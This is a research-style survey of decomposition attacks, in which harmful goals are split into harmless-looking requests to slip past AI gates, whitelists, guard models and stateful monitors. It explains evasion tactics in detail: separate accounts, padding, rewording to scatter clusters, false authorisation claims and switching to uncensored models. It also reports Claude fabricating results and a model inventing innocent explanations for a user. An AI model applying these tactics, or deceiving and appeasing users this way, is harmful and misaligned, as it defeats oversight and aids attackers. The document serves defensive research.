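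Assuming independence makes little difference at low block rates. No matter how the decisions depend on each other, the chance that all five jobs pass without retries is between $1-5b$ and $1-b$, or 90% to 98% at a 2% block rate. To stop 90% of plans, a gate would have to block at least 18% of jobs on average, even if it never blocked more than one job in the same plan.

Retrying is less certain to work. A gate with fixed rules returns the same decision for the same request, so the thief would have to reword it. Gates built on language models are less consistent, as Ma and colleagues showed by testing their own gate repeatedly.

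Splitting a goal into more pieces makes the plan more likely to be blocked. If each job has a 2% chance of being blocked, a plan with 20 jobs instead of five gets through in full 66.8% of the time. The planner therefore has a reason to use the fewest pieces that will still look harmless.

A cleverer operator would mainly refuse requests for the photograph, the one job that might make a careful person pause. Blocking nine in ten requests for pictures of loading bays would not affect the families and sculptors. By this arithmetic it would stop 90% of plans, but that assumes the thief gives up after a refusal. In practice the thief would take the photograph in person. All the figures overstate how well the gate works, because they treat every piece as a necessary step.

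### Judging a step by the steps before it

Noyan's banned combinations restrict what an AI agent may hold at one time. A rule that takes the agent's earlier actions into account can also restrict what it does next. For example, a service could refuse a van only to someone who has just photographed a loading bay.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by following a program step by step and halting it before a violation. One of his examples allows a program to read files and send messages, but not to send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if it tries to send a message.

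Schneider shows that any rule a monitor can enforce this way must meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge a run without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties. Some still can't be enforced, because the monitor has no way to stop the forbidden event. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because halting a program doesn't stop time from passing.

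The gallery theft raises the same difficulty. No request to the AI agent corresponds to the theft, so the monitor has nothing to halt, even though "no theft" sounds like a safety property. The monitor's last chance to step in is at the fifth errand, when its record of the thief is the same as its record of an honest customer who ordered the same five things. Any rule that stops the thief also stops the customer. In Schneider's account, a monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than its designer wanted, but the stricter rule also forbids some harmless runs.

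A service that refuses the full set of five, or asks a person to review it, can inconvenience far fewer customers than one that blocks single jobs. If one customer in 100 ordered each of the five things in a given month, and the orders were unrelated, only one in ten billion would order all five. Some real orders are related, since people who hire vans often buy crates as well, but the full set would still be rare.

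The thief can respond by buying the uniforms in a shop, which leaves only four orders on the record. A rule that reacts to any three of the five would catch this, but it would also catch many more house movers. Schneider points out a related weakness in his own example, where the rule works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the program. In the gallery example, the monitor would need a record of every way to get a van.

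### Whose past counts

A rule about earlier steps has to specify whose steps count. Financial firms faced this problem long before AI agents existed, because an analyst who has seen one company's secrets shouldn't advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989) turned the firms' practice into a mathematical model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*.

The model sorts files into company datasets and groups the datasets of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. Suppose a firm holds files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening a file on Oil Company A, the analyst may still open the bank's files but can never open those of Oil Company B. An analyst who opened Oil Company B's files first could never open Oil Company A's.

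To apply the rule, the computer keeps a table $N$ in which $N(u,c)$ is true if user $u$ has ever opened file $c$. Each file has a conflict class $x$ and a company $y$. User $u$ may open file $r$ only if

$$x_c \neq x_r \ \text{ or } \ y_c = y_r \qquad \text{for every } c \text{ with } N(u,c) = \text{true}$$

The same request can therefore be allowed for one person and forbidden for another, a distinction that a whitelist of task types doesn't make. The rule suits finance because advising two competitors is itself wrong. But a service that put "photograph a loading bay" and "hire a van" in the same class would turn away a haulier who wanted the photograph to check whether a van would fit.

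The model also depends on identifying the user, who Brewer and Nash insist must be a human being. If the table recorded each combination of user and program separately, one person could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. An AI service that keeps a separate history for each session or account has the same gap.

Brewer and Nash prove that if a class contains $m$ companies, at least $m$ people are needed to open every file in it. A firm can use this result to decide how many analysts to employ, and a planner can use it to work out how many people or accounts would be enough to collect everything the wall keeps apart. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, describes the aim as preventing conflicts of interest "for individual consultants". Brewer and Nash also add a rule that stops one analyst from copying a company's secrets into a file that another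 analyst can read. But their table covers only what users have opened on the computer, so it can't prevent two analysts from sharing secrets in conversation.

A more recent rule remembers less. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, within one session, an AI agent should have at most two of three properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
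- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An AI agent that needs all three properties must either be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions, or start a new session with an empty context. Meta drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta" in writing the rule, which targets prompt injection. Removing any one of the three properties breaks the attack.

For that threat, it is sensible to restart the count in a fresh session, because the planted instruction disappears with the old context. But a dishonest user remembers the plan across sessions, so the thief can order the van in one and the crates in the next. When a session does require supervision, the person approving the AI agent's bookings may be the thief. Meta itself cautions that satisfying the rule doesn't deal with "attacker uplift", the help an AI agent gives someone with harmful aims.

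The rule also inconveniences honest users. The travel assistant in Meta's example has to ask for confirmation before each reservation or deposit, and Meta expects that some popular uses, such as background jobs, will be hard to fit within the rule.

### Following the data

A monitor can also track information from one tool to the next, regardless of when each step happens. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that does this. It builds a graph of users, AI agents, tools and databases, adding an arrow whenever information passes between two of them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what kind of action it performs, how sensitive that action is, whether its output is private and whether its output is trustworthy.

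SEAgent's rules describe forbidden paths, such as any path from untrusted outside content to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. Suppose a text message contains an instruction to uninstall a work app. The AI agent that reads messages passes the instruction to the agent that manages settings, which tries to uninstall the app. Each agent is using a tool it is normally allowed to use, but SEAgent blocks the uninstall command because the path from the message to that command is forbidden.

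SEAgent reduced the share of successful attacks to zero in tests with planted instructions. Without any defence, 39.14% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of such tests. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more, which came from two cases involving Wikipedia. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, wrongly flagged 18.31% of two-tool tasks. Ji and colleagues wrote SEAgent's rules for the same classes of attack they tested, so new attacks might succeed more often, but the results show that rules about combinations don't have to ruin an AI agent's usefulness.

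They do so only for combinations in which data moves from one tool to another inside the system. In the thief's errands, the photograph of the loading bay goes to the thief, who looks at it and then types a request for a van of the right size. The thief connects the two jobs outside the system, so the graph contains only two separate requests from a user. Adding an arrow through the user wouldn't help, because it would connect every job a customer orders to all of that customer's later jobs.

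Several of SEAgent's design choices reduce false blocks but also limit what the graph covers. SEAgent clears the graph after each round, which is one request and the work that follows. Ji and colleagues explain that a permanent graph would link a web search to a later, unrelated request for a photo and flag an attack. A language model can bring back earlier entries that the new request needs, but a van booking doesn't need the photograph, so that entry would stay out of the graph. Each user has a separate graph, so a second account starts with an empty one. If no rule matches a path, SEAgent allows the action, so it works as a blacklist of combinations and misses any harmful combination that isn't listed.

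The definition of an attack also doesn't cover what the thief does. Ji and colleagues count an action as privilege escalation if it falls outside the smallest set of actions that the user's request requires. The thief's request requires every step in booking the van, so none of those steps counts as escalation.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a wider record, in which a central server checks tool calls from many AI agents on different machines. The server's rules can refer to an agent's identity and session history, so they can cover a sequence of actions as well as a single call. The paper gives no measurements of how well this works, and the server receives calls only from agents that someone has connected to it.

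Suppose three companies each run a perfect monitor over all their own AI agents, and the thief spreads the errands among them. Schneider showed that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules at once. But each company can write rules only about steps that reach its own monitor. None of them can write "No van from the second company after a photograph from the first", and no combination of their separate rules has the same effect. To enforce that rule, the first company would have to tell the second which customers had ordered photographs, and nearly all of those customers would be honest.

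## What tests and attackers' logs show about split tasks

AI agents refuse far fewer harmful tasks when the tasks are split into pieces. In tests from 2026, six of seven agents refused about nine in ten harmful office tasks given whole, but at most about one in six when the same tasks came in pieces. Criminals and at least one state-backed group have also split tasks this way in real attacks. However, this evidence is about models' own refusals and harm classifiers, and a category whitelist works differently.

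As early as 2024, researchers showed that a guarded model can leak forbidden knowledge through its answers to a series of smaller questions. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that testing models individually is inadequate because an attacker can combine several safe ones. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that a weaker model without safeguards could complete some harmful tasks only by consulting a stronger, guarded one.

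### Office crimes in three to nine pieces

The most detailed test on AI agents is DecompBench, from *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Its 253 harmful tasks are set in a simulated company with a database, a code-hosting site, file storage and a chat service. Nearly half involve falsifying audit records or committing financial crimes, such as tampering with invoices. The rest include stealing data, destroying systems and harassing employees.

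The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand. Each one is a chart of steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. They filled in the templates with actions from a catalogue of 335, such as querying a database or posting a message. Every task had to meet four conditions:

- The task as a whole is harmful.
- It takes several dependent steps.
- It divides into pieces that are each harmless.
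- It is too hard for a weak model that has no safeguards.

The last condition matters because an attacker would have no reason to split a task that a weak model could complete on its own. The researchers checked it by giving all 253 tasks, unsplit, to a small version of Llama 3.1 that no longer refuses anything. The model attempted every task and completed none.

A language model then divided each task into three to nine pieces, six on average, for a total of 1,522. To check that the pieces looked harmless, the researchers used three guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They had not used any of the three to build the tasks or the pieces. The guard models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the pieces harmless. One person also reviewed a random sample of 150 pieces and agreed with the guard models' labels 94.7% to 98.7% of the time.

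This is good evidence that the pieces look harmless in isolation, but weaker evidence about what a check on their effects would find, because the guard models judged the wording of each request and not the resulting change to the company's records. Even the strictest guard model would have stopped at most 21% of the tasks. It flagged about 53 pieces, and the 21% assumes that each belonged to a different task and that one flag was enough to stop a task.

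The researchers gave each AI agent each task both as a single request and as a sequence of pieces. They cleared the conversation after each piece to imitate a planner who uses separate accounts, so only changes to the company's systems carried over. A task counted as refused if the agent declined any piece, and as completed only if it passed every checkpoint, such as a particular row appearing in a database. The researchers used fixed rules to judge about three quarters of the checkpoints and a language model to help judge the rest.

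| AI model | Refused, whole | Refused, in pieces | Completed, whole | Completed, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

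GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 refused two to three times as many split tasks as the smaller models from the same companies. This is some progress, but refusals explain only part of their lower completion rates. Of the split tasks that GPT-5.6-sol failed to complete, 32% involved a refusal. In the rest it tried and made mistakes, often because it overthought the task, according to the researchers. The share of failures involving a refusal was even lower for the other models, down to 2.8% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Defenders can't count on models making such mistakes, because developers work to fix them.

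The refusal rates for split tasks also imply very low refusal rates for individual pieces. If a task has six pieces and the model decides on each one independently, a 16.6% refusal rate per task corresponds to

$$1 - (1 - 0.166)^{1/6} \approx 3.0\%$$

per piece. For GPT-5-mini the figure is about 1.0%. Both are close to the 2% block rate that rarely stopped the gallery thief. The researchers also didn't reword refused pieces and try again, as a real planner could.

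The researchers chose tasks for DecompBench that divide cleanly, so its results don't show how often harmful goals in general can be split. That choice seems to have lowered the refusal rates. The researchers also ran three of the models on MT-AgentRisk, a set of harmful tasks that other researchers had taken from existing benchmarks and then split. The models refused between 7.4% and 24.4% of those tasks, compared with 1.8% to 6.2% in DecompBench. A goal that divides awkwardly leaves more signs of harm in its pieces. The models still completed 45% to 51% of the split tasks in MT-AgentRisk. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* reports similar results on the larger DecomposedHarm dataset, with an average success rate of 87% against the older GPT-4o.

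### How much the pieces help, and how visible they are

An attacker who gets answers from a guarded model may not have needed them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measured what the guarded model adds. They call the difference misuse uplift:

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $T$ is a set of harmful tasks, $r_{\text{attack}}(T)$ is the share that an attacker completes with the guarded model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}(T)$ is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone.

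Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses first appeared in June 2025. A later revision added GPT-5, which came out that August. The other six models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The results show how well splitting worked against that generation of models, and current ones may respond differently.

To measure uplift, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models without safeguards can answer. Only about 1% of 4,800 candidates passed the filters, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and some on cybersecurity. The table shows the share of the biology questions that an attacker answered correctly by each of three routes. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse.

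| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most against GPT-5, the model that best resisted direct questions and jailbreaks. It helped little against o3-mini, which answered most of the questions even without splitting. When Brown and colleagues used biology questions that models answer willingly, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. The gain on harmful questions therefore comes from getting around refusals rather than from the extra computing. This suggests that attackers will have more reason to split tasks as developers strengthen refusals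 and jailbreak defences.

GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, but the attacker still reached the right answer to about half of the original questions because a partial set of replies was often enough. Refusing the same share of requests would stop nearly every plan with five necessary steps.

The increase from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, though. Refusals count as wrong answers, but an attacker could get some questions right by guessing, and the weak model alone scores close to that level. The test also has only 50 questions, and its "correct" answers are those on which three strong models agreed. Choosing the right option on a biology test doesn't show that an attacker could cause harm in a laboratory.

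The second half of the study tests whether a defender could detect split queries. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful query a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on split queries. After training on a fifth of the test queries, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split queries.

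The "harmless" queries in this comparison were also pieces of biology questions, ones that came from a dataset about hazardous knowledge and that the models would answer. Harmful pieces are probably harder for the detector to tell apart from these than from requests for recipes and holiday plans.

Detection improved when the detector could use a user's history. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious queries and gave them to a model to judge together. AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models and from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller. False alarms still increased sharply when harmful queries made up only a small part of a user's history.

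### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that used splitting on a large scale. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computers. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

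The attackers had built a program that kept track of the overall plan and divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked. It handed these tasks to separate instances of Claude, collected the results and chose the next task. Anthropic says each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

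Besides splitting up the task, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. Some of the recorded work, such as extracting scrambled passwords from a database or creating a hidden account, would look alarming without that story, unlike the gallery thief's van booking. So the case shows that splitting and lying work together, but not how far splitting alone would have got the attackers. Anthropic's account also leaves out the requests, so outsiders can't judge how innocent they looked.

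Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The company first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. By then some of the break-ins had already succeeded. A planner that spread five subtasks over two weeks would produce far less traffic, so this kind of detection would be much less likely to work.

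Claude also sometimes made the attackers' work harder. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that this approach has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. Much of the program that the 2025 group had to build is now available as free software. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are among all misuse.

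### Logs from the attackers' side

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study based on records from attackers' computers, mainly prompt logs from programming assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was an effective way around safeguards. Its clearest example is Hephaestus, a set of tools that ran break-ins from start to finish without human help. Its operators defined more than a dozen AI agents with separate roles and 15 written procedures, each for one stage of an attack. No agent had the whole objective. The operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

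But many attackers didn't need to split their tasks. One of the most common methods was to claim ownership of the target, which the models often accepted without proof. In one case, a man wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old email addresses. The AI called the plan "phishing-adjacent" and objected that people on one of his lists had never signed up for his service. When he replied that they were former users, the AI withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers. Describing the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report security flaws, was similarly effective.

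The models did sometimes require proof of authorisation. One asked a user for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. Another refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, although in other conversations the same user got help with password attacks after saying "my own server". Talos's case studies suggest that the safeguards were more inconsistent than absent, but Talos concludes that they "did not provide much protection".

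Objections could also come too late. A user with little knowledge of programming asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test his home network. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic tool, when he already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Any defence against split goals has this problem, because refusing the last subtask does little if the earlier ones were enough to achieve the goal.

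Talos doesn't report how often each method worked. Its sample also includes only attackers who left their logs exposed, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

Talos found that an attacker's existing skill limited how much AI could add. Novices got programs that technically worked but couldn't improve them, while experts built tools that surprised the researchers. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The two findings may be compatible, because dividing an attack among a dozen AI agents and combining their results takes skill, even if it isn't skill at writing code. If so, many would-be attackers can't split a difficult goal well, although free software is making it easier.

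Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to get a model with safeguards to look for flaws in a Telegram app. When it refused, he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In at least one attack, his AI agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. This case shows that switching models can work, but it is the only one Talos describes in detail, so we don't know how common switching is.

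How much a planner loses by switching models depends on which others are available. The weak Llama model in DecompBench refused no tasks but didn't complete any either. GLM-5.3, which is also free to download, completed 53.0% of the split tasks. Brown and colleagues point out that modest further training can remove the safeguards from downloadable models. A planner with such a model and the hardware to run it might not need to split the goal.

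### Which task types the work would have matched

None of these sources includes a test of a category whitelist against a dishonest task-giver. The researchers who studied splitting measured refusals and harm classifiers. Noyan tested gates, as did Ma and colleagues, but both studies assumed honest users. A direct test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could run DecompBench's 1,522 pieces and ordinary office requests through a gate like Noyan's, then count how many harmful tasks have every piece approved and how many honest requests fail.

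Until someone does this, the success rates above can't serve as estimates for a whitelist. A harm classifier checks whether a request looks dangerous, whereas a whitelist checks what type of request it is. A travel company's whitelist would block all 253 DecompBench tasks, however finely an attacker split them. But a whitelist that allows "update database records" could let through a subtask that a guard model would have flagged.

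This table lists the types that the recorded work would plausibly have fallen under. These are only guesses, because no operator's list exists for these cases.

| Recorded work | Likely task type | Who needs that type honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Altering invoices in DecompBench | Document and database updates | Accounts staff |
| Answering the smaller biology questions | Science questions | Students and researchers |
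| Scanning networks and checking passwords in the espionage campaign | Security testing | Companies testing their own defences |
| Sorting stolen data and writing it up | Data analysis and documentation | Almost any office |
| Mailing millions of old addresses | Email marketing | Shops and publishers |
| Building a tool to flood computers with traffic | Software development | Programmers |

A narrow whitelist would have stopped most of this work at its first step. But the attackers in these cases chose general programming agents, which are useful because they can do many things. A whitelist broad enough for such an agent would probably include most of the types in the table.

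DecompBench is the most favourable case for a whitelist, because the targets are the company's own systems. Falsifying an audit record requires changing it, so splitting the task can't remove that step. Few office workers need an AI agent to do this, and only 8 of the 335 actions in the benchmark's catalogue are labelled "log manipulation". Besides leaving that category off the whitelist, the company would need a fixed rule that blocks the agent from writing to the audit table, because an agent with general permission to write to the database may be able to change that table too.

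Invoice fraud is harder to stop with a category whitelist. An accounts assistant has to change invoices, so a whitelist that allows corrections also allows fraudulent changes.

Security testing has the same problem, because it is lawful only with the system owner's permission. Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. The type "security testing" would cover both the paid work and the crime. A gate could do better by allowing tests only on named systems, if the owners confirmed the names. Talos found an apparently honest bug hunter whose instruction file listed which systems he could test and which were off limits. But he had written the file himself, and a dishonest user could do the same.

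One attacker in the Talos study had a permission file for his AI agent that resembled a whitelist. It contained 121 approved command patterns, including commands to check whether credentials worked on GitHub and other services. The list let the agent run with few interruptions in an operation that stole credentials. A whitelist can restrain a dishonest user only if the operator keeps it where the user can't edit it, which rules out a settings file on the user's own computer.

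## Monitors that remember earlier requests

A whitelist checks the type of each request separately, so the first fix is to add a stateful monitor, which checks whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. In tests, such monitors catch most split goals that arrive in a single conversation. False alarms are the bigger problem, because harmful sequences are rare and a large service handles millions of legitimate ones.

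### One judgement after each request

A sequential monitor is a second program, usually a language model, that follows a conversation and gives a new judgement whenever it grows. With the gallery thief, it would work roughly like this:

1. The thief asks for a photograph of the loading bay. The monitor reads the request and gives it a suspicion score, say 2 out of 10.
2. The score is below the operator's threshold, say 7, so the AI agent goes ahead.
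3. The thief asks for a van. The monitor reads both requests together and gives a new score.
4. The same happens for the crates, the uniforms and the ticket, with the monitor rereading everything each time.
5. If a score reaches the threshold, the monitor blocks the AI agent's next action and ends the session or alerts a person.

Pramod and colleagues write the stopping point as

$$t^*(\theta) = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \geq \theta\}$$

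where $C$ is the set of points at which the monitor gives a judgement, $\sigma_t$ is its score at point $t$ and $\theta$ is the threshold. If no score reaches $\theta$, the monitor never steps in. A lower threshold stops more thieves and also more people moving house, so operators have to decide how many false alarms they can afford and set the threshold from there.

Rereading earlier requests takes a lot of compute. For ten requests of equal length, a stateless check reads ten requests in total, while a sequential monitor reads $1 + 2 + \cdots + 10 = 55$. To check every conversation, a service therefore needs a monitor that takes little compute to run.

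### DecomposedHarm

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested whether a cheap monitor is good enough. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks, which include jobs for AI agents, requests for images, and questions to answer. Each task also has a version split into harmless-looking pieces. The harmful agent jobs are split into three to thirteen pieces, with a median of seven.

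The monitor reads all the user's requests so far and judges them together. With a carefully written prompt, a lightweight model reached a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed the guard model Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The paper calls guarding against split goals with such monitors "surprisingly easy".

A second team, Pramod and colleagues, has since got similar results. They turned the 582 harmful agent jobs and 583 honest ones into full conversations, with a newer model playing the AI agent, and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. Two of the original DecomposedHarm prompts caught 94.4% and 94.9% of the harmful conversations, and the team's own sequential monitor caught 95.6%. Each was allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of honest conversations, a generous limit for a real service.

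A monitor that read only the AI agent's current message caught 78.4% under the same allowance. Memory added about 17 percentage points, but most of these split goals could be caught without it. The pieces in DecompBench were better disguised, since guard models let nearly all of them through. The 93% may therefore partly reflect pieces that were easy to spot, and a planner who splits a goal more carefully could evade the monitor more often.

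A planner can also pad the sequence with unrelated requests, such as one for a recipe between the requests for the van and the crates. There is conflicting evidence on whether this works. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper with 50 agent tasks, found that splitting harmful tasks into subtasks cut the refusal rate of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 50% to 10%. Off-the-shelf models used as monitors judged up to 86% of cases correctly, but their accuracy fell drastically when the researchers mixed in unrelated subtasks. Simple prompt changes, combinations of several monitors and more capable models didn't reliably help.

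The DecomposedHarm paper reports the opposite, that its monitors "remain robust" even when many random tasks accompany the pieces of a harmful goal and an automated attacker searches for weaknesses. This result probably deserves more weight, because the dataset is about ninety times larger and the researchers wrote the prompt specifically for this task. But the prompt may not work against other styles of padding.

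### When the alarm comes

DecomposedHarm counts any alarm as a success if the monitor raises it at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. An alarm on the first request therefore counts, even if nothing suspicious has happened yet.

Pramod and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts an alarm only if it falls within a harm window. The window opens when the AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message conversation, the window opens when the agent commits to sending a company's staff an email designed to steal their passwords, and closes when the agent sends the stolen data to the attacker.

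By this measure, the sequential monitor's score fell from 95.6% to 16.6%, almost entirely because it raised alarms too early. It was often just one message early, because it reacted to the user's request and the window starts with the agent's reply. A version with the same memory that rated only the agent's current action scored 43.3%, and the best monitor in the study scored 49.5%.

An early alarm still stops the crime, so these low scores are a poor measure of safety. They matter more for fairness, because a monitor that stops people before they have done anything wrong is relying on a guess. Any alarm in the gallery case would be a guess, since the AI agent never does anything harmful and the harm window never opens.

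### Reading the reply as well

The DecomposedHarm monitor checks only the user's requests, not the model's responses. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves out essential information. The same questions about a dangerous chemical can be harmless if the model answers in general terms but harmful if it supplies the missing detail.

Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation together with the model's draft reply, before the user sees it. It then passes or blocks the reply. The aim is to block at the first turn where the user would have enough information to carry out the harmful goal:

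$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$ including the draft reply, $g$ is the harmful goal, and $\text{Suff}$ equals 1 if a capable person could achieve $g$ with the information in $x_t$. TurnGate doesn't receive $g$ and has to infer it.

To train it, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful and 8,000 honest conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity and marked the decisive turn in each harmful one. They rewarded a small, 4-billion-parameter model for blocking at that turn and penalised it for blocking too early or too late, or for blocking an honest user. The table compares the model with other monitors on conversations held back from training. A miss means the monitor let the decisive reply through.

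| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful conversations missed | Honest conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and draft reply | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt | Conversation and draft reply | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 as a sequential monitor | User's requests only | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| TurnGate | Conversation and draft reply | 17.7% | 16.6% |

GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt also read the reply but missed most of the harmful conversations, so reading the reply isn't enough by itself. The training on decisive turns seems to make the difference.

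The sequential monitor did far worse here than in the DecomposedHarm study, even when it used a strong model. One likely reason is that Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that use the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones. This makes the test harder than everyday traffic, so TurnGate would probably block fewer than one in six ordinary users. But the test is realistic for chemists and security engineers, who would be wrongly blocked most often.

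TurnGate is weaker against a persistent attacker. When an automated attacker could see which replies were blocked and try other routes, it succeeded 26% of the time in one round of five attempts and almost 68% after five rounds. TurnGate also does worse on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful conversations about cybersecurity.

### Grouping requests across accounts

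A sequential monitor's memory ends with the conversation. Two designs from 2026 look for related requests in everyone's traffic instead.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group whole transcripts. Brown also led the study that found better detection when a monitor could use a user's history. The newer system works in four steps:

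1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together.
3. The system adds the transcript to the nearest existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request itself looks suspicious, or if its group has collected enough suspicious transcripts, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the request.

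The last step is slow but rare, so about 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay.

Brown and colleagues spread each cyberattack over several accounts and hid it in ordinary programming and web traffic. With ten honest conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the attacks and refused something in 2.35% to 3.09% of honest conversations. The standard monitor alone caught 75.0% with a similar rate of false alarms. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the system caught 65.8% and the standard monitor 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of honest conversations.

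Grouping helps, but detection got worse as honest traffic grew, and even at a hundred to one, the share of misuse was much higher than most services would expect. The method also needs the pieces to resemble one another. Six testers with full access to the system spent two months attacking it and found that changing the vocabulary could scatter one plan across neighbouring groups. The researchers then had the system check several related groups at once. Pieces of one computer attack often share a target or purpose that shows in the text, but an order for crates and an order for a van may have nothing in common.

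In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to represent requests as points, with the pieces of one harmful goal close together, however different their wording, and honest requests away from them. TwinGate uses no account information and blocks a request whose point is very close to that of an earlier one. Before that check, a second, untrained model looks for an older request that the new one nearly repeats. If it finds one, TwinGate copies the older decision. Copying decisions protects people who ask common questions, but it would also help the gallery thief, whose request for a van would go through if a family's nearly identical request had been allowed last week.

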